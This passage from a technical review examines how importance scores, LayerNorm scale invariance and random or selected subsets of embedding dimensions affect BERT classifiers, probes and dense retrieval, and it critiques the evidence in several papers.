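The small probability shows that the lists are not independent random draws. This is expected, because Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned all four classifiers from the same pretrained model, bert-base-uncased, with a small learning rate of 0.00001. All four started with the same first-layer weights, so large weights on dimension 401 could explain why it recurs across datasets as well as across samples. The datasets are also similar, and Res15 and Res16 overlap.

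A useful comparison would start from a BERT pretrained from a different random seed. The numbering of dimensions is arbitrary, so there would be no reason to expect dimension 401 again. If the new model also had a few dimensions that recurred across all four datasets, that would suggest pretraining regularly produces such dimensions.

### Why signed shares can mislead

All the measures above use absolute or squared scores, because signed scores can cancel when added. The sign shows whether a dimension raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the output. For example, the signed scores (6, −2, 1, −1) add up to only 4, so the first dimension would hold 150% of the total. In transformers, normalisation can even make the total zero for every input.

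Suppose the output f depends on a vector x only through a normalisation that ignores the vector's length. Then:

f(cx) = f(x) for every c > 0

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0, by differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1

The left side of the second line is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. The result is a special case of Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, which *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) states in general form.

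At x = (3, 4), the function f(x) = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) has output 0.6 and gradient (0.128, −0.096), so the scores are 0.384 and −0.384. Each dimension has half of the absolute total, but shares of the signed total are undefined because that total is zero. The signed scores also sum to zero when someone attributes the cosine similarity of two text embeddings to the dimensions of one of them, because cosine similarity, like f, ignores the vector's length.

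In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove the result for any differentiable loss, at the last hidden state of models that normalise before each block and once more at the end. They also show that without the final normalisation, the sum for the usual training loss is negative whenever the correct token has the highest logit. So the signed total partly reflects the architecture, whatever the input.

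The result does not hold for every hidden state. Each block adds its output to the unnormalised vector, so doubling the vector changes its size relative to the block's output. The model's output can therefore change, and the sum need not be zero.

BERT's input embeddings are a mixed case. BERT adds the word's embedding w to a position embedding and a segment embedding, which marks whether the word belongs to the first or second text, and applies LayerNorm to the sum. The scores for the full sum therefore add up to zero, but those for w alone add up to minus the total for the other two embeddings. This means the dot product of the gradient and the word embedding is as much a score for the word's position and segment, with the sign reversed, as it is for the word.

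LayerNorm also ignores any constant added to all entries, so by the same argument the entries of each gradient add up to zero. This may partly explain why the mean gradient and the dot product did so poorly for BERT in the planted-token tests by Bastings and colleagues. If they took gradients at the word embeddings, the true mean was zero for every word, and only rounding error could have produced a ranking by the mean.

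In practice the sum is not exactly zero, because LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that the total before the normalisation equals the total after it multiplied by

1 − Var/(ε + Var) = ε/(ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the vector's entries. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives BERT's default ε as 10⁻¹². With a variance of 0.001, the factor is about one in a billion. Dividing a dimension's score by such a total would give an enormous and meaningless share.

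#### Integrated gradients from a zero baseline

Integrated gradients should avoid this, because by completeness its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. With a zero baseline, however, the problem returns. As *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) proves, the gradient of a scale-invariant function at αx is 1/α times its gradient at x. Software approximates the integral with n evenly spaced steps, α = 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, which gives

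IGᵢ ≈ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

Every dimension's score is its gradient-times-input score multiplied by the same number, about 4.5 for 50 steps. The scores still add up to zero, and their ranking and absolute shares are the same as with gradient times input, despite the extra computation.

This does not contradict completeness, which Sundararajan and colleagues prove for continuous functions. A function that depends only on a vector's direction is discontinuous at the zero vector, which has no direction. Adding ε makes the function continuous, but almost all of the change in its output then happens very close to zero. With the values above, it happens around α = 0.00003, while a 50-step approximation first evaluates the gradient at α = 0.02. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that for any fixed number of steps, the integrated gradients of LayerNorm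 from zero approach zero as ε does.

For BERT's word embeddings, the usual zero baseline removes only w. The position and segment embeddings remain, so the vector entering LayerNorm does not shrink to zero and this result does not apply.

Absolute and squared shares are safer because their terms cannot cancel in the total. The zero-sum condition hardly changes the chance levels in the table, since it removes only one of 768 degrees of freedom. For analyses that need signs, Ali and colleagues propose treating LayerNorm's denominator as a constant when computing gradients, which makes the layer linear and preserves the total. They tested this on SST-2, a set of movie reviews, by starting from a blank sentence and restoring the highest-scoring words first. The probability of the correct class, averaged over the steps, rose from .847 with ordinary gradient times input to .907 with the constant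 denominator.

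## How well do models perform on a few selected dimensions?

Even if a few dimensions hold most of the attribution, they may not be enough for the task. Researchers have tested this by discarding most of a vector's dimensions and measuring how well the model performs with the rest. BERT, for example, can classify the sentiment of a film review almost as well from two dimensions as from all 768.

To interpret a model's performance on a few selected dimensions, readers need to know how the researchers chose the dimensions and whether they tested the choice on new data. Among thousands of candidate subsets, some will do well by luck, so scoring the best subset on the data used to pick it overstates its performance. Readers also need to know whether the researchers trained a new classifier on the selected dimensions or kept the original one, because keeping the original is a harder test.

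### Removing 85% of the dimensions

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to count surplus dimensions. They studied BERT-base and XLNet-base, which are similar in size, on four word-tagging tasks and seven sentence tasks. For each model, they concatenated the input embedding and the outputs of all 12 layers, which gave 13 × 768 = 9,984 dimensions.

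They first removed near-duplicate dimensions. They computed the correlation r between every two dimensions across a text, then clustered the dimensions without task labels, using 1 − |r| as the distance. They kept one random dimension per cluster and trained a new classifier on the dimensions they kept. On average, this left 1,488 of BERT's dimensions (a cut of 85%), and the average score hardly changed (88.2 against 88.3).

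The reported removal rate for XLNet is 92%, but that is based on an average of 830 remaining dimensions across only the four tagging tasks. The average across all eleven tasks is about 1,514, which makes the overall removal rate for XLNet 85% as well.

Because the pool combines dimensions from all 13 layers, the removal percentages may largely reflect duplication between layers, and they are much weaker evidence of redundancy among the 768 dimensions of one layer. Layers revise the vector by addition, so a dimension in one layer tends to correlate with the same dimension in the next. Under a stricter clustering threshold, about 95% of the clusters contained dimensions from a single layer or from adjacent ones. Deleting 12 of the 13 layers would remove 92% of the pool, and for the tagging tasks the clustering left about 790 of BERT's dimensions, slightly more than one layer. A single layer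 was also enough for many tasks. For example, BERT's sixth layer alone tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the whole pool.

Dalvi and colleagues then used the labels. They trained a linear classifier on all 9,984 dimensions, ranked the dimensions by its weights, and retrained on the top-ranked ones to find a small set that kept at least 97% of the full score. For BERT, that set had 10 dimensions for recognising duplicate questions, 30 for sentiment and 750 for chunking, which divides sentences into phrases. The claim that at least 92% of dimensions can be removed for any task comes from the chunking result, and 750 is again nearly a full layer. Accuracy on duplicate questions was 90.8% with 10 dimensions and 91.2% with all of them, which is a far stronger result. They selected dimensions on training data and scored them on separate data, so luck in the selection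 is unlikely to explain this result.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of dimensions in this pool. When Dalvi and colleagues clustered more aggressively and kept about 778 dimensions for the sentiment task, accuracy fell to 56.5%, but 30 dimensions selected using the labels reached 88.4%. They count a dimension as redundant if it duplicates another or is irrelevant to the task, so their totals combine the two cases.

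### Reading BERT's answer from two or three dimensions

Fukuhata and Kano avoided the pooling problem by selecting dimensions within a single layer. In their April 2025 study, they fine-tuned BERT-base separately on eight English tasks from the standard GLUE collection. For each task, they added a linear layer that took as input all 768 dimensions of the final vector for the marker token BERT places at the start of a text. After training, they set all but two or three of those dimensions to zero without changing the linear layer.

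The researchers drew pairs and triples of dimensions at random, ranked them on validation data, and tested the best ones on separate data. They did not train a new classifier, which could have compensated for the missing dimensions. The table gives the test score of the subset that did best in validation. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for STS-B and CoLA, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

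| Task | What the model judges | All 768 | Best pair | Best triple, large search | Best of 75 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a review | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 90.1 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| QNLI | Whether a text answers a question | 88.7 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 88.8 | 86.1 | 86.5 | 83.6 |
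| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 77.9 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 67.5 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 62.1 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 53.1 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 49.5 |
| MNLI | Whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 83.2 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 71.2 |

With only two dimensions, models scored within three points of their full-vector score on most tasks. Some of the differences are noise. When Fukuhata and Kano repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds, the full-vector score varied by about three points on RTE and four on CoLA. It varied by only 0.2 points on MNLI, so the eight-point loss there is too large to be noise.

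MNLI is the only one of these tasks with three labels, which may explain the loss. With three labels, the prediction depends on two differences between logits instead of one, and the same two dimensions have to capture both accurately. Adding a third dimension raised the score by almost four points, even though the search covered only 752 triples, compared with 2,945 pairs.

The last column is the most informative about redundancy. There are about 75 million possible triples, but searching just 75 random ones scored less than two points below the large search on SST-2, QQP and QNLI. If only one triple in a thousand were that good, 75 draws would include one about 7% of the time. Good triples must therefore be fairly common, and the label cannot depend on one special set of dimensions. On MNLI the gap was more than seven points, so good triples are rarer there.

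Importance scores for single dimensions did not reliably identify good pairs. Fukuhata and Kano took the best triples for each task, removed one dimension at a time, and collected the five dimensions whose removal reduced performance most. On STS-B, the ten pairs of those five had test correlations between −6.4 and 58.8, far below the 86.1 of the best random pair. A dimension can be vital within one triple but contribute little in other combinations, which a ranking of single dimensions does not account for.

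Two models can also have the same average score but make different errors. On CoLA, the best pairs of dimensions matched the full vector overall, but all five top pairs misjudged some grammatical sentences with unusual word order that the full vector got right.

### Does fine-tuning spread the label over many dimensions?

Fukuhata and Kano also trained classifiers with BERT's layers frozen, using two new layers instead of one. The frozen model reached 78.4% on SST-2 with all 768 dimensions, compared with 94.2% for two dimensions after ordinary fine-tuning. The frozen model scored 19.7 on STS-B and zero on CoLA. So the pretrained vector did not contain the answer in a form these small classifiers could use, and fine-tuning must have made it available.

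The training equations suggest why it would appear in so many dimensions at once. Let hᵢ be the final vector's i-th entry and W_cᵢ the weight that connects it to the logit for class c. The usual classification loss L then has the gradient

∂L/∂hᵢ = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) · W_cᵢ

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The new layer's weights start as small random numbers, almost none of them exactly zero. Training therefore pushes nearly every dimension in a direction that depends on the label. If the rest of the network can follow these pushes, most of the 768 dimensions will end up holding a noisy copy of the label, and a few copies will be enough to recover it.

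This argument comes from the equations, and the frozen-layer experiment supports only part of it. Fukuhata and Kano tested the frozen model only with its full vector, so we don't know how well it would perform with two dimensions. They also tested one rival explanation, dropout, which zeroes random entries during training and so favors networks that keep copies. On MRPC, training without dropout gave slightly fewer good pairs but much the same pattern.

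The earlier results from Dalvi and colleagues also fit the argument. Their sentence tasks used fine-tuned BERT models and needed 10 to 320 dimensions, while their tagging tasks used BERT without fine-tuning and needed 290 to 750. However, the tagging tasks had more labels, from 22 to 1,272 per task, which could also explain some of the difference. The argument applies most directly to the final layer and does not explain the concentrated gradients that Cheng and colleagues found at the input embeddings.

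### Do linguistic properties sit in few dimensions or many?

Probes can show where a model represents a single property, such as verb tense, without any fine-tuning. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) searched for grammatical properties in word vectors from 36 languages. A simple search that adds one dimension at a time and trains a new probe for each candidate would need about 38,000 probes per property to choose 50 of 768 dimensions.

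They designed a probe that needs training only once. For each value of a property, such as past or present for tense, they fitted a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ to the full vectors. To see how well dimensions 12 and 40 predict tense, we take entries 12 and 40 of each μ and the matching 2 × 2 block of each Σ, then use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each tense. This requires no retraining because any subset of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian.

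At each step, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues added the dimension that most improved predictions on validation data, and they measured the results on test data. In the final layer of multilingual BERT, about 35 dimensions were enough for a typical property, and adding more helped little. For fastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, about 10 were enough. They concluded that fastText concentrates grammatical information more than BERT does. But fastText vectors usually have 300 dimensions, so the two models differ less in the share of dimensions needed, which is about 3% for fastText and 5% for BERT.

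Part of the levelling off may come from the probe. Real embeddings are not exactly Gaussian, and the estimated information fell after a certain number of dimensions, which could not happen with a perfect probe. The accuracy figures also need a baseline. For Latin, the probe reached slightly over 65%, but always guessing the most common value would have scored 65%.

Saniya Karwa and Navpreet Singh used more controlled sentences in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*. They had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of nine properties. The sentences in each pair differ only in that property. One negation pair is "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". They averaged BERT's final-layer vectors over each sentence, then scored each dimension by combining a statistical test of whether its value shifts between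 the paired sentences, its mutual information with the label, and its weight in a linear classifier.

They then added dimensions in order of score, training a new classifier each time, until accuracy reached 95% of what a classifier achieved with the full vector. Most properties needed fewer than 12 dimensions. Factuality ("is red" against "could be red") needed 4, emphasis 19 and definiteness ("the" against "a") 25. These counts may be slightly too low because they used test accuracy to decide when to stop. The tasks are also easy, since a single added or changed word reveals the answer in most pairs.

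In their cross-checks, the 100 lowest-scoring dimensions for definiteness predicted it with 54% accuracy, close to chance, compared with 94.5% for the full vector. This suggests that the information is concentrated in higher-scoring dimensions. But the top 25 dimensions for emphasis, a different property, predicted definiteness with 84% accuracy. Either the two properties share some dimensions or information about definiteness is available in several places.

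A much larger model shows a similar result. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, Aviss (2026) modified Google's Gemma 3 27B to run several passes before producing each token. Extra passes sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Aviss trained a probe to predict this from the 5,376 dimensions of the hidden state at layer 15, at the first generated token. When Aviss zeroed the dimensions with the smallest weights, without retraining the probe, the top 761 reproduced the probe's results exactly. Aviss then tested those 761 one by one and discarded every dimension that made no difference, which left 107, or 2% of the total.

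Aviss pruned and scored the set on the same 198 science questions that had supplied the probe's training data. In a later check on held-out questions, a new linear probe on the 107 dimensions caught 39 of 48 cases where the model should have stopped, while the original type of probe on the full state caught 29. This comparison is biased towards the smaller set because the pruning had already used the held-out questions.

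Aviss calls the 107 dimensions essential because zeroing any one of them makes the probe worse. But one-by-one pruning would produce this result even if each of them had a copy among the discarded dimensions, because once one copy is gone, the probe depends on the other. The procedure finds one small set of dimensions that is enough, and there may be many others.

### Search: a different subset for each query

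The studies so far used one set of dimensions for a whole task, but a search engine can choose a new set for each query. In dense retrieval, a neural network turns the query and each document into vectors q and d, and the engine ranks documents by the dot product Σ qᵢdᵢ. Setting an entry of q to zero removes that dimension from every comparison without changing the stored document vectors.

Faggioli and colleagues proposed dimension importance estimation, or DIME, in 2024. D'Erasmo, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, describe how it works:

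1. Encode the query as q.
2. Obtain a vector p for a document that is probably relevant. This can be the top result of an ordinary search, or an answer written by a language model.
3. Multiply the two vectors elementwise, which gives each dimension the score uᵢ = qᵢpᵢ.
4. Rank the dimensions by score, keep the top k, and search again with those alone.

The score uᵢ is dimension i's contribution to the similarity between q and p. It also equals the similarity's gradient times input with respect to the query, because the derivative of Σ qᵢpᵢ with respect to qᵢ is pᵢ.

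Take q = (0.6, 0.5, −0.4, 0.5) and p = (0.8, −0.1, −0.5, 0.1). The scores are 0.48, −0.05, 0.20 and 0.05, so with k = 2 the method keeps dimensions 1 and 3. Now compare a relevant document A = (0.7, 0, −0.6, 0.1) with an irrelevant document B = (0.3, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6):

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All four dimensions | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Dimensions 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

With the full vectors B ranks first, because it matches the query on dimensions 2 and 4. After the selection, A ranks first.

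#### Subtracting irrelevant documents

A dimension can score highly under DIME even if it does not distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones. ECLIPSE, the contrastive variant, therefore averages a few documents from the bottom of a list of 1,000 results to get a vector m, and uses the score

uᵢ = α · qᵢpᵢ − β · qᵢmᵢ

where α and β are adjustable weights. In the example, suppose the irrelevant documents also average 0.8 on dimension 1. With α = β = 1, that dimension's score drops from 0.48 to zero.

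For the geology query "What is an active margin?", plain DIME returned a document about financial margins among its first errors. ECLIPSE, the contrastive version, returned one about continental margins instead. Across four test collections and three retrieval models, ECLIPSE scored at least as well as plain DIME in every comparison. But D'Erasmo and colleagues report the best result over several values of k, and ECLIPSE has more settings to adjust than plain DIME, so some of its advantage may come from tuning.

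The largest gains in that study came from answers written by GPT-4. With the Contriever model on one collection, the full vector scored 0.677 on nDCG@10, a 0-to-1 measure of the first ten results that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. Plain DIME scored 0.692 when it selected dimensions using the top search result and 0.745 when it used GPT-4's answer. Much of the second gain may come from GPT-4's knowledge of the subject, which influences the choice of dimensions.

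#### A statistical rule for how many to keep

The best k varies between models and collections, and these benchmarks have no validation queries for choosing it. *Statistical Foundations of DIME* (D'Erasmo, Campagnano and colleagues, January 2026) notes that researchers often tune k on the test queries, which makes the method look better than it would be in use. The paper derives a threshold that needs no tuning.

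The paper models the query vector as a true information need θ plus random noise with variance ε² in every dimension. Keeping dimension i adds an expected squared error of ε², while replacing it with zero adds θᵢ². So keeping dimension i lowers the expected error only if θᵢ² > ε².

Both quantities are unknown, but we can estimate them from DIME's scores. If a relevant document p is also θ plus noise, independent of the query's noise, then qᵢpᵢ equals θᵢ² on average. Since qᵢ² averages θᵢ² + ε², the mean of qᵢ² − qᵢpᵢ over all dimensions estimates ε². In the four-dimensional example this gives 0.255 − 0.17 = 0.085, and the rule again keeps dimensions 1 and 3. The independence assumption is doubtful when p comes from a search, because p was selected for its similarity to q, which includes the query's noise.

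The table shows nDCG@10 for the full vector and then for this rule with the top two search results as feedback. The rule required no relevance labels or new training, so a working search engine could obtain these gains.

| Model | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | Robust 2004 | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 0.645 → 0.650 | 0.646 → 0.645 | 0.384 → 0.386 | 92–93% |
| Contriever | 0.677 → 0.695 | 0.666 → 0.687 | 0.480 → 0.481 | 46–55% |
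| TAS-B | 0.719 → 0.738 | 0.685 → 0.707 | 0.428 → 0.444 | 43–52% |

Two of the models did as well or slightly better with about half their dimensions. ANCE could lose very few before its results got worse, and with only 40% of its dimensions, its score on the 2019 queries fell to 0.552. All three models have 768 dimensions, so the share a search needs depends on how the model was trained, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

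#### Gains that depend on knowing the answer

Some researchers use the test query's relevance labels to select the dimensions, and present the results as upper bounds. These bounds can be large, but they are weak evidence that the discarded dimensions were harmful, because choosing dimensions to suit a known document will promote that document even if the vectors are meaningless.

A calculation with random vectors shows how strong this effect is. If a query q and a document d are independent random vectors of length 1 with 768 dimensions, their similarity is close to zero. Keeping only the dimensions where qᵢdᵢ is positive, about half of them, raises it to about 0.32 (1/π), while other random documents typically stay within 0.03 of zero. The chosen document would outrank millions of others. DIME in practice has a milder form of this problem, since it favours whatever document it used as feedback,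 relevant or not.

Wu, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Learning to Select*, repeated the upper-bound experiment and found that the gain peaked at about 20% of the dimensions. They also tried to get such gains without knowing which documents were relevant. For each training query vector q, they scored each dimension i as qᵢ(pᵢ − nᵢ), where p is a weighted average of the documents labelled relevant and n is the average of 64 irrelevant documents that the engine had ranked highly. They then trained a single linear layer to predict these scores from the query vector alone, so it can pick dimensions for a new query without labels or a first search.

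They tested seven embedding models, with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, on new queries from three collections. Performance typically plateaued at about 20 to 40% of the dimensions. Their main results give the best score on the test queries over 50 values of k, the percentage of dimensions kept. One of those values is 100%, so no method can do worse than the full vector by this measure, and small gains mean little. They also report more realistic scores with k fixed at 30%. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the score rose from 0.776 to 0.897 on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, from 0.681 to 0.696 on the web-search collection MS MARCO, and from 0.440 to 0.455 on the medical collection NFCorpus.

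The selector learned from relevance labels, so the gains might come from the labels and not from dropping dimensions. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained an adapter, a linear transformation of the vectors that learns from labels but keeps every dimension. On SciFact the adapter alone raised the OpenAI model's score to 0.871, most of the way to 0.897. With k fixed at 30%, the selector beat the adapter in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and collection, tied in one and lost in five. When they replaced the human labels with queries written by a language model, the OpenAI model's best score on SciFact was only 0.778. On MS MARCO these queries worked much better, giving the GritLM model most of the gain that human labels did.

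The selected dimensions differed greatly between queries. For two models with 4,096 dimensions, Wu and colleagues had the selector choose half of the dimensions for each query, then compared 20,000 pairs of queries. The overlap, defined as the number of dimensions in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.34 to 0.37. Two random halves would have an overlap of 0.33. Similar queries shared more dimensions than dissimilar ones, but there was hardly any fixed set of dimensions that was important for search in general. In the sentiment classifiers that Cheng and colleagues studied, by contrast, the same dimensions kept recurring.

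## Do randomly chosen dimensions perform as well?

Cheng and colleagues got about the same accuracy from the 100 to 300 dimensions with the largest gradients as from all 768, but they did not test random sets of the same size. A simple calculation shows why that comparison matters. Suppose a review's label y is +1 or −1, and each of 768 dimensions equals y plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. Any one dimension gives the right label 58% of the time. Averaging k dimensions divides the noise by √k, so the accuracy is Φ(√k/5), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below z. Any 100 dimensions give 97.7%, and all 768 give almost exactly 100%. The top 100 dimensions under any ranking, even by index number, would therefore nearly match the full set with 13% of the dimensions, although all the dimensions are equally informative.

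### Random subsets in image models

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested random subsets of neurons (hidden dimensions) in 30 pretrained image models. They coined the term "diffused redundancy" for the hypothesis that many random subsets of a layer's neurons, once large enough, perform about as well as the whole layer. They mainly used one layer, the last before the classifier, whereas Dalvi and colleagues pooled 13 layers.

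They measure the redundancy of a layer with N neurons as

DR = 1 − f*/N

where f* is the smallest subset size at which random subsets reach, on average, a fraction δ of the full layer's performance. If δ is 0.9 and DR is 0.8, a random 20% of the neurons is enough for 90% of the full accuracy. Nobody can test every subset, so they drew five at each of a few sizes and trained a new linear probe on each one.

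The table shows f*/N, the share of neurons needed when they are chosen at random, with δ = 0.9. All six models were trained on ImageNet-1k, a large collection of labelled photographs. The columns are four other image-classification tasks.

| Model | Neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
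| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, these shares come to between 100 and 205 neurons in every model, even though the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. This fits the calculation above, where accuracy depends on the number of noisy copies and not on the share. The 90% threshold is lenient, since a model with 90% accuracy can fall to 81% and still meet it. But a random 20% of ResNet50's neurons also met a stricter threshold on CIFAR-10, coming within 5% of the full accuracy. On Flowers, which has 102 classes, the same layer needed 80% of its neurons even at the lenient threshold, so the redundancy depends heavily on the task.

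Accuracy varied little between random draws of the same size. Nanda and colleagues also compared k random neurons with the first k principal components, the k directions along which the data vary most. The principal components did better when k was below about 20% of the layer's neurons, and the two were nearly equal above that. Random directions, each a mixture of all the neurons, did clearly worse than randomly chosen neurons.

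Redundancy largely disappeared in narrow layers. A ResNet50 retrained with only eight neurons in its final layer needed over 90% of them. Training methods that discourage neurons from duplicating or relying on one another made almost no difference. Dropping neurons reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes, which an average over all classes can hide.

### Halving text embeddings

In November 2025, Takeshita and colleagues reported a similar experiment on language in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*. They evaluated six text encoders, models that produce a final embedding for a whole text, on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. They removed either the last K% of the dimensions or a random K%, repeating the random removal ten times.

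The table shows the percentage of the full embedding's score that remained with half the dimensions. For comparison, Takeshita and colleagues halved the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), fitted to 20,000 sentences.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Retrieval: random half | Retrieval: PCA | Classification: random half | Classification: PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
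| Contriever | 768 | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

The paper summarises the loss as less than 10%, which fits every result except Contriever's 12.7% loss on retrieval. PCA did better on classification for every encoder but worse on retrieval for Contriever and E5-large, perhaps because the sentences used to fit it were unlike the search documents. Removing the last dimensions gave much the same curves as removing random ones. Five of the six encoders stayed above 80% of their full score until about 80% of the dimensions were removed, and E5-Mistral kept 90% of its retrieval score with a tenth of its dimensions.

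The scores differed little between the ten random draws. If an encoder depended on one particular dimension, about half of the draws would delete it, and the scores would vary widely between draws. These embeddings therefore do not depend on a handful of irreplaceable dimensions.

An importance score can therefore add little when half the dimensions are kept. The choice of dimensions matters more when few are kept, as Dalvi and colleagues found with their 30 sentiment dimensions. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that keeping a fixed prefix of the vector gave limited or inconsistent gains in search, compared with learning which dimensions to keep for each query. Neither random-subset study examined BERT's input embeddings, where Cheng and colleagues found the uneven gradients, so we don't know whether 100 random dimensions would have matched their top 100.

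### Three explanations for the small losses

Takeshita and colleagues tested whether three known properties of embeddings explain the small losses in performance. One is anisotropy, the tendency of vectors for different texts to crowd into a narrow cone and leave much of the space unused. Contrastive training spreads the vectors out by pulling those of related texts together and pushing others apart. The researchers trained BERT and T5 this way, saved versions during training, and removed half the dimensions from each version's embeddings. If the unused space explained the small losses, the removal should have hurt performance more as training went on.

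The share of the score that remained after halving hardly changed, and it correlated only weakly with two measures of anisotropy. The correlations were 0.36 and −0.47 for T5, in the direction the explanation predicts, but −0.35 and 0.39 for BERT, in the opposite direction.

The same trained versions were used to test whether dimensions duplicate one another. The average correlation between dimensions over 10,000 Wikipedia paragraphs was also weakly related to the share of the score that survived, at 0.45 for T5 and −0.30 for BERT.

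These results are weaker evidence against redundancy than they seem. The average correlation between dimensions stayed near 0.09 in T5 and 0.07 in BERT throughout training, so the experiment hardly varied the suspected cause. Small correlations are also compatible with a lot of redundancy. In the example with 768 noisy copies of a label, two dimensions have a correlation of only 1/(1 + 25) ≈ 0.04, yet any 100 dimensions can replace the full set.

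The remaining candidates were outlier dimensions, which have extreme average values. Each encoder had between 1 and 32. Removing them had about the same effect as removing the same number of other dimensions, except in E5-Mistral, where the retrieval score was 0.651 instead of the expected 0.626.

### Are hundreds of dimensions harmful?

After rejecting these explanations, Takeshita and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured the average score again. In every encoder, removing some dimensions raised the score, and they called these "degrading" dimensions. They proposed that random removal lowers the score only slightly because it deletes helpful and harmful dimensions together.

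| Encoder | Degrading for retrieval | Degrading for classification |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 595 of 768 (77%) | 246 (32%) |
| Contriever | 498 of 768 (65%) | 398 (52%) |
| E5-large | 308 of 1,024 (30%) | 430 (42%) |
| E5-Mistral | 2,652 of 4,096 (65%) | 1,932 (47%) |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 117 of 384 (30%) | 182 (47%) |
| Sentence-T5 | 204 of 768 (27%) | 277 (36%) |

Removing a single dimension has a tiny effect. For E5-large, the plotted classification scores run from about 0.7140 to 0.7146. The retrieval scores come from NanoBEIR, a reduced benchmark of 13 datasets with about 50 queries each. If a query has one relevant document and that document slips from first place to second, the query's nDCG falls from 1 to 0.63, which lowers the overall average by 0.37/(50 × 13), or about 0.0006. The retrieval plots for most encoders span only 0.003 to 0.004, so a few swaps between neighbouring documents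 are enough to change whether a dimension counts as degrading.

Noise alone need not produce an even split either, because every removal is compared with the same full-vector score. If the full vector happens to rank relevant documents just below irrelevant ones on several of these queries, most small changes will improve the score, and if it happens to rank them just above, most will reduce it. The 77% figure could therefore arise even if no dimension is harmful on new queries. In MPNet, the encoder with that figure, removing a random half of the dimensions still lowered retrieval performance.

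The overlap between datasets also looks like chance. No dimension was degrading in all 13 retrieval datasets. If each of the 768 dimensions had an independent 50% chance of being degrading in each dataset, the expected number would be 768/2¹³, or about 0.1. Takeshita and colleagues point out that over 20% of MPNet's dimensions were degrading in five datasets. If the chance is lowered to 40% to allow for removals that change nothing, the binomial formula gives 22%.

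They then removed only the degrading dimensions. Sentence-T5's retrieval score rose above that of the full embedding, while Contriever's fell more slowly than when they removed the last dimensions. However, they used NanoBEIR both to identify these dimensions and to measure the gains, and they describe no held-out queries, so the selection may have inflated the gains. Identifying the dimensions on half of the queries and testing on the other half would show whether they consistently hurt retrieval or only appeared to by chance.

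Wu and colleagues provide better evidence for unhelpful dimensions, since they obtained gains on new queries. They conclude that many dimensions are unhelpful for retrieval, not merely redundant. But their selections varied from query to query, so a dimension that hurts one search may help another. By contrast, *More Than Efficiency* (2026) reports from a control experiment that deleting a random 10% of an embedding's dimensions is unlikely to improve retrieval.

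### Does the prompt change the redundancy?

*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Hayato Tsukagoshi and Ryohei Sasano, June 2025) supports the redundancy explanation. They studied encoders that take an instruction with the text, such as a request to classify it or to find matching documents. In most experiments they kept the first d dimensions of the embedding, and when they checked random dimensions instead, the results were similar.

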